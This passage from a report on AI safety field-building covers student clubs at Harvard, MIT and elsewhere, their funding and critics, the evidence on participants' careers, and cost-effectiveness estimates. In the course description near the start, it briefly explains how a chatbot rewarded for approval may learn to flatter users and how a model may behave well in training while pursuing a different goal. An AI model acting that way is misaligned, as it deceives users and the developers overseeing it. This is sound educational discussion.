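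Davies wanted a club separate from effective altruism, so that people could join for other reasons, such as finding the research interesting. He focused its meetings on research and kept talk of human extinction to a minimum. He also made them easy to attend. Members met for two hours on Monday evenings and ate dinner. They spent about half the time reading papers in silence before discussing them, so nobody had homework and everyone had done the reading.

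By March 2023 the club had 35 members from Harvard and MIT, and about 50 other students were taking its reading course, according to Nyandoro's student newspaper article, *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*. The club has since renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). According to its *AISST Membership Application*, the club has around 95 members from Harvard College and the graduate schools, including law, business and government. The page is undated but seems to be from 2024 or 2025, so the club may be larger now.

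MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also began in 2022. *About MAIA* introduces it as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI, which is much blunter than Davies's approach. The physicist Max Tegmark is its faculty adviser. On its home page, MAIA claims more than 300 active members and 1,300 people in its online chat group, but the university's register of clubs lists 127 members. Both counts could be right, because MAIA also admits independent researchers and students from other universities, who may not appear on the register.

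### A first-year student's route

Suppose Leah, the pupil whose school had no mathematics team, gets into MIT and sees a notice for MIT AI Alignment's reading course. She needs no background in AI, though the organisers especially encourage people with some machine learning experience to apply. In autumn 2026, applications closed on 23 September and the course started the next week. According to the club's *Get Involved*, about ten students meet weekly with two facilitators, and the club provides dinner. The course takes two hours a week for eight weeks, or 16 hours in total. Catherine Low's courses at a New Zealand school were just as long, but the MIT club has much more to offer a student afterwards.

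MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) begins with neural networks and forecasts of AI progress. Students then study two ways training can go wrong. The first is a failure of outer alignment, in which developers reward a system for the wrong thing. A chatbot rewarded whenever users like its answers, for example, may learn to flatter them. The second is a failure of inner alignment, in which the system learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. It could still behave well throughout training, and the difference would show only when its circumstances changed. The course also covers possible catastrophes, technical safety methods, policy and careers.

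Harvard's technical course has the same length and format, but applicants should already know the basics of machine learning. The club that runs it, the AI Safety Student Team, reports in *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* that it has had over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted about half, a much larger share than Leaf accepts. *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* gives similar figures for the club's separate policy course, and the MIT club sends students interested in government to that course. Columbia's club, CAIAC, uses the same model, with dinner and no homework, according to its *Technical Fellowship*. Students in its harder second course, the *Advanced Technical Fellowship*, must be fluent in the programming language Python and do about three hours of independent work a week.

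Clubs also use the reading course to find future members. The Harvard AI Safety Team's *Guide to HAIST's Intro Fellowship* describes how organisers emailed participants about further programmes and, more importantly, spoke in person to those who seemed a good fit. They also encouraged members to spend time in the office while a course was meeting nearby, so that newcomers would enjoy the atmosphere. This is normal for a student club, but it means that Leah's decision to stay may depend on whether the organisers noticed her and whether she liked the people, as well as on what she thought of the arguments.

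More than 70 students take the Georgia Tech AI safety club's course each semester, and its members published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years, according to Georgia Tech. In 2025–26, which its leaders call an outlier year, the club placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) advise other clubs to look for talent among the people taking the course and to invest heavily in those they find. With this approach, a club can admit half its applicants and still spend most of its effort on a few.

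To become a member at MIT, Leah would submit a further application for the club's board to consider. It takes about an hour and includes a technical part. Members can use the office at any hour and get free computing power for experiments. They discuss new research every week and meet visitors in small groups. Recent visitors have come from OpenAI, Redwood Research (a safety research organisation) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Harvard's club offers much the same and says it has a high bar for membership.

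Each semester the two clubs run joint weekend workshops, from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon, for members and students who have recently finished a reading course. According to the AI Safety Student Team's *AISST/MAIA Workshops*, participants hear talks, hold small discussions and work on short research sprints with people from AI companies and safety organisations. At past workshops students have built from scratch a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

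Between semesters, Leah could join CAMBRIA, a bootcamp that requires only Python and introductory linear algebra and is designed to teach students to reproduce published machine-learning papers. She would then be ready to join a research project with other members or apply to a mentored programme.

The largest of these is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which Kairos runs. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board describes it as part-time and remote, with professional researchers as mentors. A student can do it alongside a degree, even if nobody at her university works on AI safety. According to Kairos, SPAR had 309 students from 55 countries working on 80 projects in autumn 2025. For the latest round, Kairos expected to take well over 500 of 6,000 applicants. Even if it took 600, only one in ten would get in, so SPAR is now far harder to get into than Harvard's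 reading course.

Chin and Rodskog write that top students commonly go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. Leah would probably take longer, since she would also have a degree to finish.

### What members research

In the AI Safety Student Team's *AISST’s 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), the Harvard club listed more than 24 papers and policy works that its members had released since 1 June. Undergraduates led many of the projects or did a substantial part of the work:

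- Rowan Wang, due to graduate in 2027, contributed to a method that detects harmful content forming inside a language model and diverts the model toward harmless output. Because the method responds to what the model is about to produce, and not to the wording of the request, it should work against many different tricks.
- Oam Patel contributed to a study of how chatbots represent the people they talk to. The researchers found an internal estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social status. When they set the estimate of status to low, the model became more likely to recommend cheap flights.
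- Carson Ezell was a first author of a paper arguing that auditors can't properly judge an AI system if they can only send it questions and read its answers. They also need access to its internal workings and information about its training.
- Gabe Wu and Nikola Jurković surveyed 326 Harvard undergraduates. About 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Members didn't all reach the same conclusions. Ezell and a Harvard professor argued that having a government approve AI systems the way it approves drugs is currently far from realistic. Another undergraduate, Cole Salvador, wrote a report on how such an approval process could work and the obstacles to it.

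The total of 24 overstates what the club contributed. It includes everything members published, even three papers on medical scans, and several of the most productive members were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The club says that many members arrive ready to contribute, while others learn through its courses. A Harvard undergraduate who can help write a major paper might well have found a research group without the club. The MIT club's count of 43 papers by its members and alumni has the same problem.

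Harvard's club is well placed to compare the careers of applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, because it rejects about as many applicants as it accepts and most people in both groups will have jobs within a few years.

### Offices and operating costs

Both clubs belong to a larger nonprofit, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. On its fundraising page, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative explains that it concentrates on education because it believes students can quickly start doing valuable research. It also runs a research fellowship of its own, with free housing, an office in Harvard Square and up to $10,000 of computing power per person, as the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative announced on LessWrong. Its grants from Open Philanthropy include:

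| Purpose | Amount | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach and education, including both clubs | $387,741 | Open Philanthropy |
| Operating costs and office for the MIT club | $612,470 | Open Philanthropy |
| Office lease for the Harvard club | $151,678 | Open Philanthropy |
| Education and outreach at Harvard, 2023 | $550,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Operating costs of both clubs, 2024 | $1,170,000 | Open Philanthropy |
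| Workshop for organisers of university groups | $78,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Conference on artificial general intelligence, 2025 | $140,000 | Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* |

Few clubs get anything close to the $1.17 million grant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave one American organiser's budget as a typical example. It came to about $7,500, with $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

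Rent explains some of the difference, and an office may be worth its cost if students meet collaborators there. But Harvard and MIT also have some of the world's strongest students and many researchers nearby. Their clubs might do well even with a much smaller budget, so a new club at an ordinary university can't use their results to predict what its first $500 will achieve.

### Pay for student organisers

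Open Philanthropy began to fund organisers directly in 2022 through its University Organizer Fellowship, which followed an earlier programme run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Asya Bergal wrote in the announcement that Open Philanthropy wanted to support a much wider set of groups, including those focused on AI safety, forecasting or rationality. Organisers could request money for their own time and for food and supplies. According to Open Philanthropy, a group's leader could also request pay for helpers who worked less than ten hours a week.

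Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists total funding of about $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024. The money went to clubs in cities including Manila and Istanbul, and some of it paid for effective altruism groups, so AI safety clubs received less than the total.

Undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and their groups could receive up to $100,000 for expenses. The $80,000 figure drew attention. Open Philanthropy later explained that it was for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and that most organisers got much less. At the same hourly rate, a student who organised for ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would earn about $11,500.

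That is still a lot for running a student club, which most people do unpaid. Pay can make the work possible for a student who would otherwise need an evening job. It also gives an organiser a financial reason to keep recruiting for a cause she has begun to doubt.

### The Washington Post's criticism

In July 2023, the Washington Post reported on these payments. It described wealthy donors as "recruiting an army of elite college students" who would put the danger of AI escaping human control ahead of other problems. AI safety clubs had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy was paying the leaders of many of them.

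Much of the article was about Stanford, where Gabriel Mukobi had helped start a club in 2022. He planned to recruit a broad group of students and funnel the most promising toward work in the field. He wrote that, to protect its reputation, the club would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". When he advertised a for-credit seminar, he warned of human extinction and offered free bubble tea, but he didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism.

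Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's team on ethical AI, thought the movement had hijacked the conversation. She and others argued that it drew attention away from harm AI already causes, such as racial bias in mortgage decisions.

Paul Edwards, who had helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that students were learning from online forums, where authors revise their posts in response to readers' comments. He found the writing very readable but thought that it lacked the precision that comes from expert vetting and that academia was being cut out.

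The article said Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of talent. Open Philanthropy disputed that impression in its reply on the EA Forum, saying the figure was its total spending on AI over eight years. Under 5% of it, which would be less than $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. Nearly all the groups it funded had budgets far below $100,000.

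It answered Gebru's criticism by arguing that biased systems and catastrophic ones both arise because developers struggle to make AI behave as they intend, so some of the same safeguards might help with both. This is plausible for technical research, but students still have to choose how to divide their time between extinction risk and problems such as biased mortgage decisions.

The reply corrected the financial picture but left Edwards's complaint mostly unanswered. The Harvard club has since worked more with academics. In spring 2025 it organised a speaker series with the university's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society (Berkman Klein Center, *Student Leaders In AI*). Members also ran the 2025 conference with the centre. In the autumn the centre began to study the tensions between people who want faster AI progress, people worried about safety and sceptics of both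 (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Students who meet all three groups are less likely to hear only one side, though a small reading group led by committed members could still give the best objections too little time.

Edwards accepted in 2023 that there should be room to think about AI safety. But he dismissed the idea that AI could seize the computers it would need to end humanity, because he said too many humans would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. The attack on Hugging Face was nowhere near such a takeover, but it makes his confidence in human supervision less convincing.

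### Kairos takes over

Open Philanthropy first handed effective altruism student groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which says Open Philanthropy stopped taking their applications at the end of 2024. Open Philanthropy then closed its programme for AI safety groups and passed most of them to Kairos. In its announcement, it wrote that it generally preferred to move small grant programmes elsewhere, and that organisers would benefit from more active support than it had been able to give. It stressed that it still thought their work extremely valuable.

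Kairos already ran a mentoring programme for organisers that had begun at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy reports having given Kairos $886,285 for its work on advising, workshops and mentorship. On 22 July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a single programme that combined the mentoring and the funding.

A new organiser has regular calls with a mentor who has run a group before, and the two draw up a budget together. Experienced organisers can apply for funding without a mentor. Organisers also attend workshops and can use dozens of written guides. Groups without a legal entity pay for pizza or room hire with a card that has a spending limit. Previously, Open Philanthropy sent money to an organiser's bank account.

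Kairos promised to fund groups at similar levels to before, but under Pathfinder only selected graduate students can receive a stipend for their time. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists the same terms. Undergraduates can therefore no longer earn anything like $80,000, one of the Washington Post's most striking examples, through the main programme for AI safety clubs. The restriction may also make it harder for students who need paid work to lead a club.

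Kairos says that within about a year of its founding, it had helped the number of groups grow from a few dozen to nearly 100 and had distributed more than $1.4 million. Split equally among 100 groups, that would be about $14,000 each, nearly twice the typical budget in 2023. Kairos now wants to hire regional organisers to support several groups each, and to let organisers spend time with clubs at other universities.

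### Finding founders for new clubs

Chin and Rodskog found clubs at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. The count comes from the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, their Kairos-funded search for new founders. They estimate that even within the top 30, about 200,000 students attend a university without a club. They think a club starts only when a student has learned about AI safety without a local club and knows that programmes such as Pathfinder exist. That student must also be willing to speak in public, become known on campus as the AI safety person, and give up a lot of time.

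The initiative looks for such students on LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites, and asks people to refer anyone promising. Candidates have a 20-minute call about their knowledge, motives and available time. The team helps those who seem suitable to find co-founders, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. It may also provide people to do some of the organising for the most promising groups.

Its list of 36 priority universities and colleges includes Howard and Spelman, two historically Black institutions, and women's colleges such as Wellesley and Barnard. New clubs there could reach students from groups that are underrepresented among olympiad contestants. But most of the schools on the list are selective or prestigious, so a gifted student at a lesser-known university who wants a club will probably still have to start one without being approached.

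New York University is on the list too, although the Washington Post reported in 2023 that it had an AI safety club. That club has presumably closed or become inactive. Student clubs lose their leaders to graduation every few years and don't always find successors. An effort to seed clubs should therefore count both how many it starts and how many still meet after their founders have left.

### Demand since the events of 2026

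Kairos's figures show that AI's recent advances and incidents have brought more people into the field, but those figures are for SPAR. Changes in the clubs' membership are much less clear. The MIT group's autumn course began only in the last week of September, and neither it nor the Harvard club appears to have published application numbers for this semester. Harvard's figure of about a hundred applicants isn't evidence of a recent rise either, because its AI Safety Student Team used the same wording in 2024, in an earlier edition of the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. There is also no good evidence on whether the public calls to slow AI development have attracted students to the clubs or to political campaigning.

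Kairos has seen some of its participants move toward politics, including people who canvass for candidates concerned about AI safety. It also believes the field's most serious shortage has shifted from researchers to generalists, people who can run projects, organise events or start organisations. If so, a club that judges applicants mainly on machine learning may overlook some of the people the field most needs.

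Kairos reports that many of its new applications are weaker and that the number of strong ones has grown more slowly than the total. It has had to automate much of its screening. It has also planned six residential workshops between June and November, each for about 30 people, because it thinks short events are the best way to move people who already know about AI safety into full-time work. It hasn't offered a comparison with rejected applicants to support this view. Leaf's week in Oxford produced disappointing results, but its pupils were younger and many years from a first job.

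Kairos is piloting a shared database called Talent Commons to keep track of promising people. Recruiters and training programmes could use it to exchange information about participants and job applicants. Kairos describes it as based on consent, and candidates will be able to see their profiles, add to them or withdraw. It could spare applicants from filling in the same form repeatedly and help researchers find out what became of people who were turned down. But one programme's poor opinion of a young applicant could also influence the next programme's decision.

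### Doubts from inside the movement

Davies saw from the start that a safety club might do harm. A student who first hears about powerful AI at a club dinner could later build it for a company that takes few precautions. He therefore offered training in machine learning only to students who had taken an introductory course on the risks. These students have probably heard the arguments, but they may not act on them when a company offers a high salary.

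Readers on LessWrong raised a related worry when Kairos announced its $50 million. One had already warned about growing too fast and pursuing too many projects at once. Another asked how Kairos would prevent the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. Better safety work could make it easier to release more powerful systems, which might make things worse if politics is the main obstacle to a good outcome.

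An organiser of a university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for whether they care about AI going well, and helps them think about whether to work at a leading AI company at all. Kairos also supports policy and political work. The organiser argued that even if a programme accidentally trained one person who makes AI more capable for every person who makes it safer, it would probably still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety.

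The questioner wasn't satisfied, and imagined a world in which AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, and a programme trains ten more of each, making 110 and 910. If companies can always hire more capabilities researchers but can't proceed without enough safety staff, the ten extra safety researchers let them expand to 990 capabilities researchers. Capabilities staff then grow by 10%, although the programme's own trainees would have increased them by only about 1%. If a lack of safety staff isn't holding companies back, capabilities staff grow only by the ten trainees, and the ratio improves from 9 capabilities researchers per safety researcher to about 8.3.

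The organiser's argument is therefore sound only if safety staff aren't the bottleneck. That probably depends on the work. A student may speed up a developer by finding a way to make its product reliable enough to sell, or slow it down by showing that a system is too dangerous to release. The questioner wanted a robust programme that encourages people to leave a job if they come to think they are making things worse, and doubted that the movement had a good record of this.

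Clubs can also focus too much on recruiting. The director of Georgia Tech's club said that a student could do little directly about AI risk in the next three to five years, and would achieve more by convincing other capable people. That may well be right for one busy undergraduate, but if most of the students she convinces conclude the same, the club will produce many organisers and very little safety research.

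## Where participants end up

SPARC, ESPR, Atlas, Leaf and Non-Trivial don't appear to have published how many of their participants went into AI safety. Some programmes for older students have, and several hundred people in the field have answered surveys about what influenced them. The best comparisons between participants and similar people who didn't take part come from science education and public service.

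### Alumni lists and job counts

SPARC tells donors about its successful alumni but not how many it has had. Even a complete list can mislead donors who are comparing camps that admit different kinds of pupils. For example, one camp might have taught 300 olympiad medallists who already read about AI risk, and another 300 able pupils who had never heard of it.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni working in AI safety | 12 | 7 |
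| Would be doing so without the camp | 9 | 1 |
| Added by the camp | 3 | 6 |

A donor who sees only the alumni lists will prefer Camp A, although Camp B added twice as many people to the field. Camp A could also lengthen its list by choosing pupils who were even more likely to succeed, without improving its teaching.

University programmes have published a few job counts, including about 80 from Kairos and more than 15 from the Georgia Tech club in its best year. The Harvard and MIT clubs don't appear to have published any.

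The largest count comes from BlueDot, whose courses mostly reach adults. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. A different assumption would change the total considerably, to about 20 careers at 2% or about 500 at 50%.

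The count of 1,000 is also surprisingly high, since the same article puts the whole field at just over 1,000 full-time workers in 2025. Either nearly everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course, the field has grown very fast since then, or BlueDot defines AI safety roles more broadly. A broader definition seems likely to explain at least part of the high count.

### What participants report afterwards

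A small programme called Future Academy tried to find out how often people change their career plans without a course. It taught university students and young professionals, aged 24 on average, over four weekends between October 2022 and April 2023, and gave them coaching and a mentor for a project.

Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* reports that 92% of fellows said they had changed their careers in ways that would do more good. The organisers also surveyed their 30 best rejected applicants, leaving out anyone already heavily involved in effective altruism. Of the 14 who replied, 71% said the same. The difference was 21 percentage points, much smaller than the effect a reader might infer from the 92% alone.

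Even the 21-point difference is uncertain, because there were only 21 fellows and both groups were so small that the margin of error is more than 25 points either way. Rejected applicants with good news may also have been more likely to reply. Still, Impact Academy got nearly half of the rejected applicants to answer by offering a $20 gift card, so a basic comparison group need not cost much. Leaf seems to be the only programme for school pupils in this field that has reported a comparison with near-miss applicants. That comparison, from 2023, was larger than Impact Academy's and had disappointing results.

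### People already in the field

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to do a lot of good. Most worked on protecting the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at about 20 on average, and 9% did so at 16 or younger. On average, they said 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing a degree, and only five would have preferred to hear of them later.

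This is somewhat encouraging for recruiters, but Rose warns that the data are mostly success stories. The respondents seem to have started younger than effective altruists in general, since fewer than 5% of people in the movement's 2019 survey had heard of effective altruism before they were 18. Early contact may have helped the respondents, or perhaps unusually able and curious teenagers come across such ideas early and would have done well whenever they found them.

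People usually get involved in effective altruism some years after they first hear of it. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, the median age at which people got involved was 24. Rethink Priorities suspects that older members are more likely to leave, which would distort the ages in any survey of those who remain. Suppose 100 people join at 20 and another 100 join at 35. If 60 of the younger group and 30 of the older group are still there five years later, a survey will show an average joining age of 25 instead of the true 27.5.

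Rethink Priorities reports that respondents to the same survey most often first heard of effective altruism through personal contacts (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours (12.8%). Leaf's pupils also often mentioned friends.

Open Philanthropy repeated its own survey in 2023, with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They listed the four most important influences on their careers without choosing from a menu. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026):

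| Influence | People who listed it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |

SPARC isn't in the published table, which leaves out anything with fewer than five mentions. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so Leaf and Non-Trivial had little chance to appear.

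University groups reach far more people than camps do, so their lead doesn't mean that they influence each member more. Seven people would be nearly 2% of ESPR's current alumni, and a larger share of the alumni it had in 2023. The 82 people would be nearly 2% of everyone who had joined a university group only if the groups had had about 4,700 members in total. They probably had many more, because the survey covered effective altruism groups around the world as well as AI safety clubs. ESPR may therefore have influenced a larger share of its participants, although it also chose them much more carefully.

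Some of the people who listed a camp may have been its staff. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, was teaching at Atlas when he met a fellow instructor who later recruited him. A summer job like that can change an instructor's career without affecting the pupils. The 2020 survey had a similar problem with clubs, because a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited.

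Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that recruit and train people. Respondents also knew that a funder of these programmes was asking, which may have reminded them of its grantees. Sixty percent listed at least one programme or organisation that her team funded. She argues from this and from her conversations with people in the field that recruitment reliably changes careers. The survey supports the weaker claim that many people in the field remember these programmes as important.

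Much of the benefit of student groups seems to have come from a few universities. In 2020, respondents rated how much various groups had helped them, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, found that of the 66 groups respondents named, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% of the points, or 53% when Open Philanthropy gave some respondents more weight. Some of the other groups had started much later, so they'd had less time to help anyone. But the result is still a reason not to expect the average new club to do as much good as one at Harvard.

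### One career, several claims

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known ESPR alumnus in the field. His account, one of several that Bergal published, shows how hard it is to divide the credit for one career.

One ESPR participant found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through a Harry Potter story by Yudkowsky. He attended ESPR at 17 or 18, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people in the community. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group but still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to explore AI safety before he was certain it was right for him. After graduating he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships instead. He then joined Anthropic, where he found an excellent mentor and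 work that suited him.

If a participant lists ESPR, the Cambridge group and 80,000 Hours as influences, each could count him as a success, and a funder who added up their lists would count him three times. He might have gone into finance if any one of them had been missing, or he might have had so many routes into the field that he would have found another. Neither he nor anyone else can know what he would have done.

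There is somewhat clearer evidence that Harvard's club influenced two careers. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, made most of his close friends in the club and thinks he might otherwise have been more depressed and confused about what to do. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says members "believed in me" and reminded him to apply for things. Both were already interested in AI risk when they got involved, and Bergal admits that she partly cherry-picked her examples. Their accounts are mainly useful as examples of how a club can help, often through friends and personal encouragement.

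### A lottery for summer science programmes

No AI safety programme appears to have chosen its participants by lottery. *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2024) studied three science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) programmes that did. An elite technical university in the north-eastern United States ran them for high school pupils in the summer before their final year, to help more students from underrepresented groups get STEM degrees. The sample was 2,084 pupils, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*. About 35% were Black and 43% Hispanic, and their average mathematics score was two standard deviations above the national mean.

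One programme brought pupils to the campus for six weeks and another for one week. The third ran online for six months with a short visit. The economists followed applicants from the summers of 2014 to 2016 until six years after they left high school. The table adds the estimated effect of being offered a place to the results of pupils who weren't offered one:

| Outcome | No offer | Online | One week | Six weeks |
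|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the host university | 6% | 10% | 12–14% | 21–23% |
| STEM degree within six years | 52% | 55% | 64% | 64% |

The three-point gain from the online programme could be due to chance. The two residential programmes raised the share of pupils who earned a STEM degree by about 12 points, and the one-week programme seems to have worked as well as the six-week one. If the offer made no difference to pupils who turned it down, attending the one-week programme raised the chance of a STEM degree by about 14 points.

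The comparison is only partly random. The university guaranteed its highest-ranked applicants a place in one of three programmes and drew lots to decide which. Lower-ranked applicants entered a separate lottery for either the online programme or no place. Cohodes and colleagues linked the two lotteries through the online programme, which took pupils from both groups. Their estimates for the residential programmes therefore assume that they properly accounted for the differences between the groups, and several checks supported this assumption.

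These results show how an alumni list exaggerates a programme's effect. Of the pupils offered places on the one-week programme, 64% got STEM degrees, but 52% would have got one anyway, which is about four-fifths of those who did.

These results also make it harder to dismiss a ten-day camp as too short to matter. However, the programmes seem to have worked mostly by helping pupils apply to better universities, where students are more likely to finish their degrees. They didn't make pupils more interested in STEM, since 93% of each group planned to study it at the end of the summer. A questionnaire about their intended subject would have shown no effect, so surveys at the end of a camp can miss a real benefit as well as exaggerate one.

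An AI safety camp has a harder task, because most of its pupils don't already plan to work in the field. It could still help the others follow through on their plans. Leaf's help with university applications might then matter more than it seems, especially if it gets pupils into universities with strong student groups. The field would gain less than the pupil, though, because the pupil would take the place of someone who might have joined the same group.

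### Fellows and finalists in public service

*How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, a study by Harvard's People Lab, is more relevant to programmes for university students and graduates. The lab compared fellows in four American programmes that bring people into government with finalists who didn't take part. It used professional profiles to follow more than 2,000 applicants for up to 19 years.

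In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap then shrank but was still there eight years after the programme began. Finalists were just as likely to be employed, but more of them worked in universities, consulting, law or private companies.

A 30-point effect is very large, and an AI safety reading group is unlikely to match it, because these fellowships are themselves a route into government and their applicants had already decided on public service. Kairos's research training resembles the fellowships more than SPARC does. The shrinking gap suggests that Kairos's 80 placements may overstate its lasting effect, since some of those people will leave the field and some rejected applicants will enter it later.

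The People Lab didn't choose fellows by lottery, so it compared how each group's employment changed over time, which helps account for differences that existed before the fellowship. A camp for teenagers can't do the same because its applicants haven't had jobs yet. It would need to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed admission.

### The cost of a place and the break-even point

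A cheap programme can be worth funding even if it rarely changes anyone's career. The break-even point is the share of participants whose careers a programme must add to the field to justify its cost:

break-even share = cost per participant / value of one added career

The table assumes that an added career is worth $1 million to a funder. This figure is invented, and it should be net of whatever good the person would have done in another job. If the true value is $500,000, every share in the table doubles.

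| Programme | Cost per participant | Break-even share | One added career in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, online course | £250 (about $320) | 0.03% | 3,100 |
| Non-Trivial, research Fellows | $2,400 | 0.24% | 420 |
| SPARC | $3,300–5,000 | 0.33–0.5% | 200–300 |
| Future Academy | $11,000 | 1.1% | 90 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $80,000–90,000 | 8–9% | 11–13 |

The rejected applicant who criticised the scholarships estimated the Atlas figure for the first summer. It includes the venue, the instructors and the $50,000 award. Atlas spent roughly $50,000 per student in 2023, and at that level the break-even share would be one student in 20. The Leaf figure may leave out some staff time. If the true cost were twice as high, Leaf would still need to add only one career for every 1,600 Fellows to break even.

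SPARC would break even if it added one career every seven to ten summers. That seems achievable for a camp with such able pupils, though nobody has shown that it has happened. Atlas needed to add nine or ten careers from its first 111 fellows to break even. One fellow had imagined five of them becoming alignment researchers. If Atlas had caused all five of those careers, each would have needed to be worth about $2 million for the program to break even. Its founder's disappointment makes it harder to argue that the scholarships were good value, but a single exceptional researcher could be worth many times the assumed value.

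On the same assumption, the $50 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Kairos needs to produce 50 added careers. Kairos's record suggests this is possible if it caused a large fraction of the 80 moves it has counted. Some of the money will also fund work whose benefits don't appear in a count of careers.

Impact Academy tried to estimate directly how many careers it had added. Its staff scored each fellow's expected contribution before and after Future Academy, then multiplied the increase by the share they thought was due to the programme. For example, a fellow who rose from 2 to 10, with 10% of the increase credited to the programme, counted for 0.8 points. The total was 22.8 points, most of it from about four fellows. The programme cost about $230,000, or about $10,000 per point. A score of 10 meant someone on track to make a senior-level contribution who was looking for a first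 job, or had an internship, in a priority field. Adding one such person would therefore have cost about $100,000, a tenth of the assumed value of a career.

This favourable result depends on the staff's guess that they deserved about half the credit for their most successful fellows. If they deserved a twentieth, and had also overestimated their share for everyone else tenfold, the cost would rise to $1 million and the programme would only just break even.

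Estimates for camps for younger pupils also have to allow for the delay before participants start their careers. At Shlegeris's illustrative loss of 10% a year, a career that starts six years after a camp is worth about 53% as much as one that starts immediately. This would raise SPARC's break-even share to between 0.6% and 0.9%, and the first Atlas summer's to between 15% and 17%. But in the discussion of Bergal's post, one commenter said that some university students did useful work within a year of getting involved, and another said the same of some high school students.

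### Effects too small to measure

SPARC may never be able to show whether it reaches its break-even point. Suppose 0.5% of its pupils would have worked in AI safety anyway and the camp raises this to 1%. A study would need about 4,700 participants, and as many similar pupils who hadn't attended, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 pupils a summer, SPARC would take more than 150 years to reach that many participants, so a funder who waited for proof would reject the camp even if it were well worth funding.

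Expensive programmes should be able to measure whether they change students' careers. If Atlas raised the share of students who went into AI safety from 5% to 13.5%, a study could probably detect it with about 180 people in each group. Atlas's 199 students and its finalists should be enough, and a researcher could look up their professional profiles, as The People Lab did, instead of surveying them. The youngest fellows in Atlas's first year were 14 in 2022, so many of them won't have graduated until about 2030.

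## Is it right to steer minors toward one cause?

The youngest fellows in the Atlas Fellowship's first year were 14. Its funders could call the fellowship a success if it changed some fellows' careers, but the fellows could still ask whether it had treated them fairly. Philosophers have long debated a similar question, mostly about parents and religion. Their arguments suggest that a programme may teach teenagers about AI risk and invite them to work on it, but should be open about its purpose and shouldn't make it hard for them to disagree or change their minds.

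### The right to an open future

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described "rights-in-trust", which a child can't use yet but an adult can already violate. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the baby's right to walk there later. Feinberg thought adults should likewise protect a child's freedom to choose a religion or a way of life until the child is old enough to choose.

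It is less clear how many options adults have to protect. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum distinguishes three readings of this right. On the strong reading, adults must keep open as many options as possible. On the moderate reading, they must leave a reasonable range. On the weak reading, they only have to let the child develop the ability to make her own decisions.

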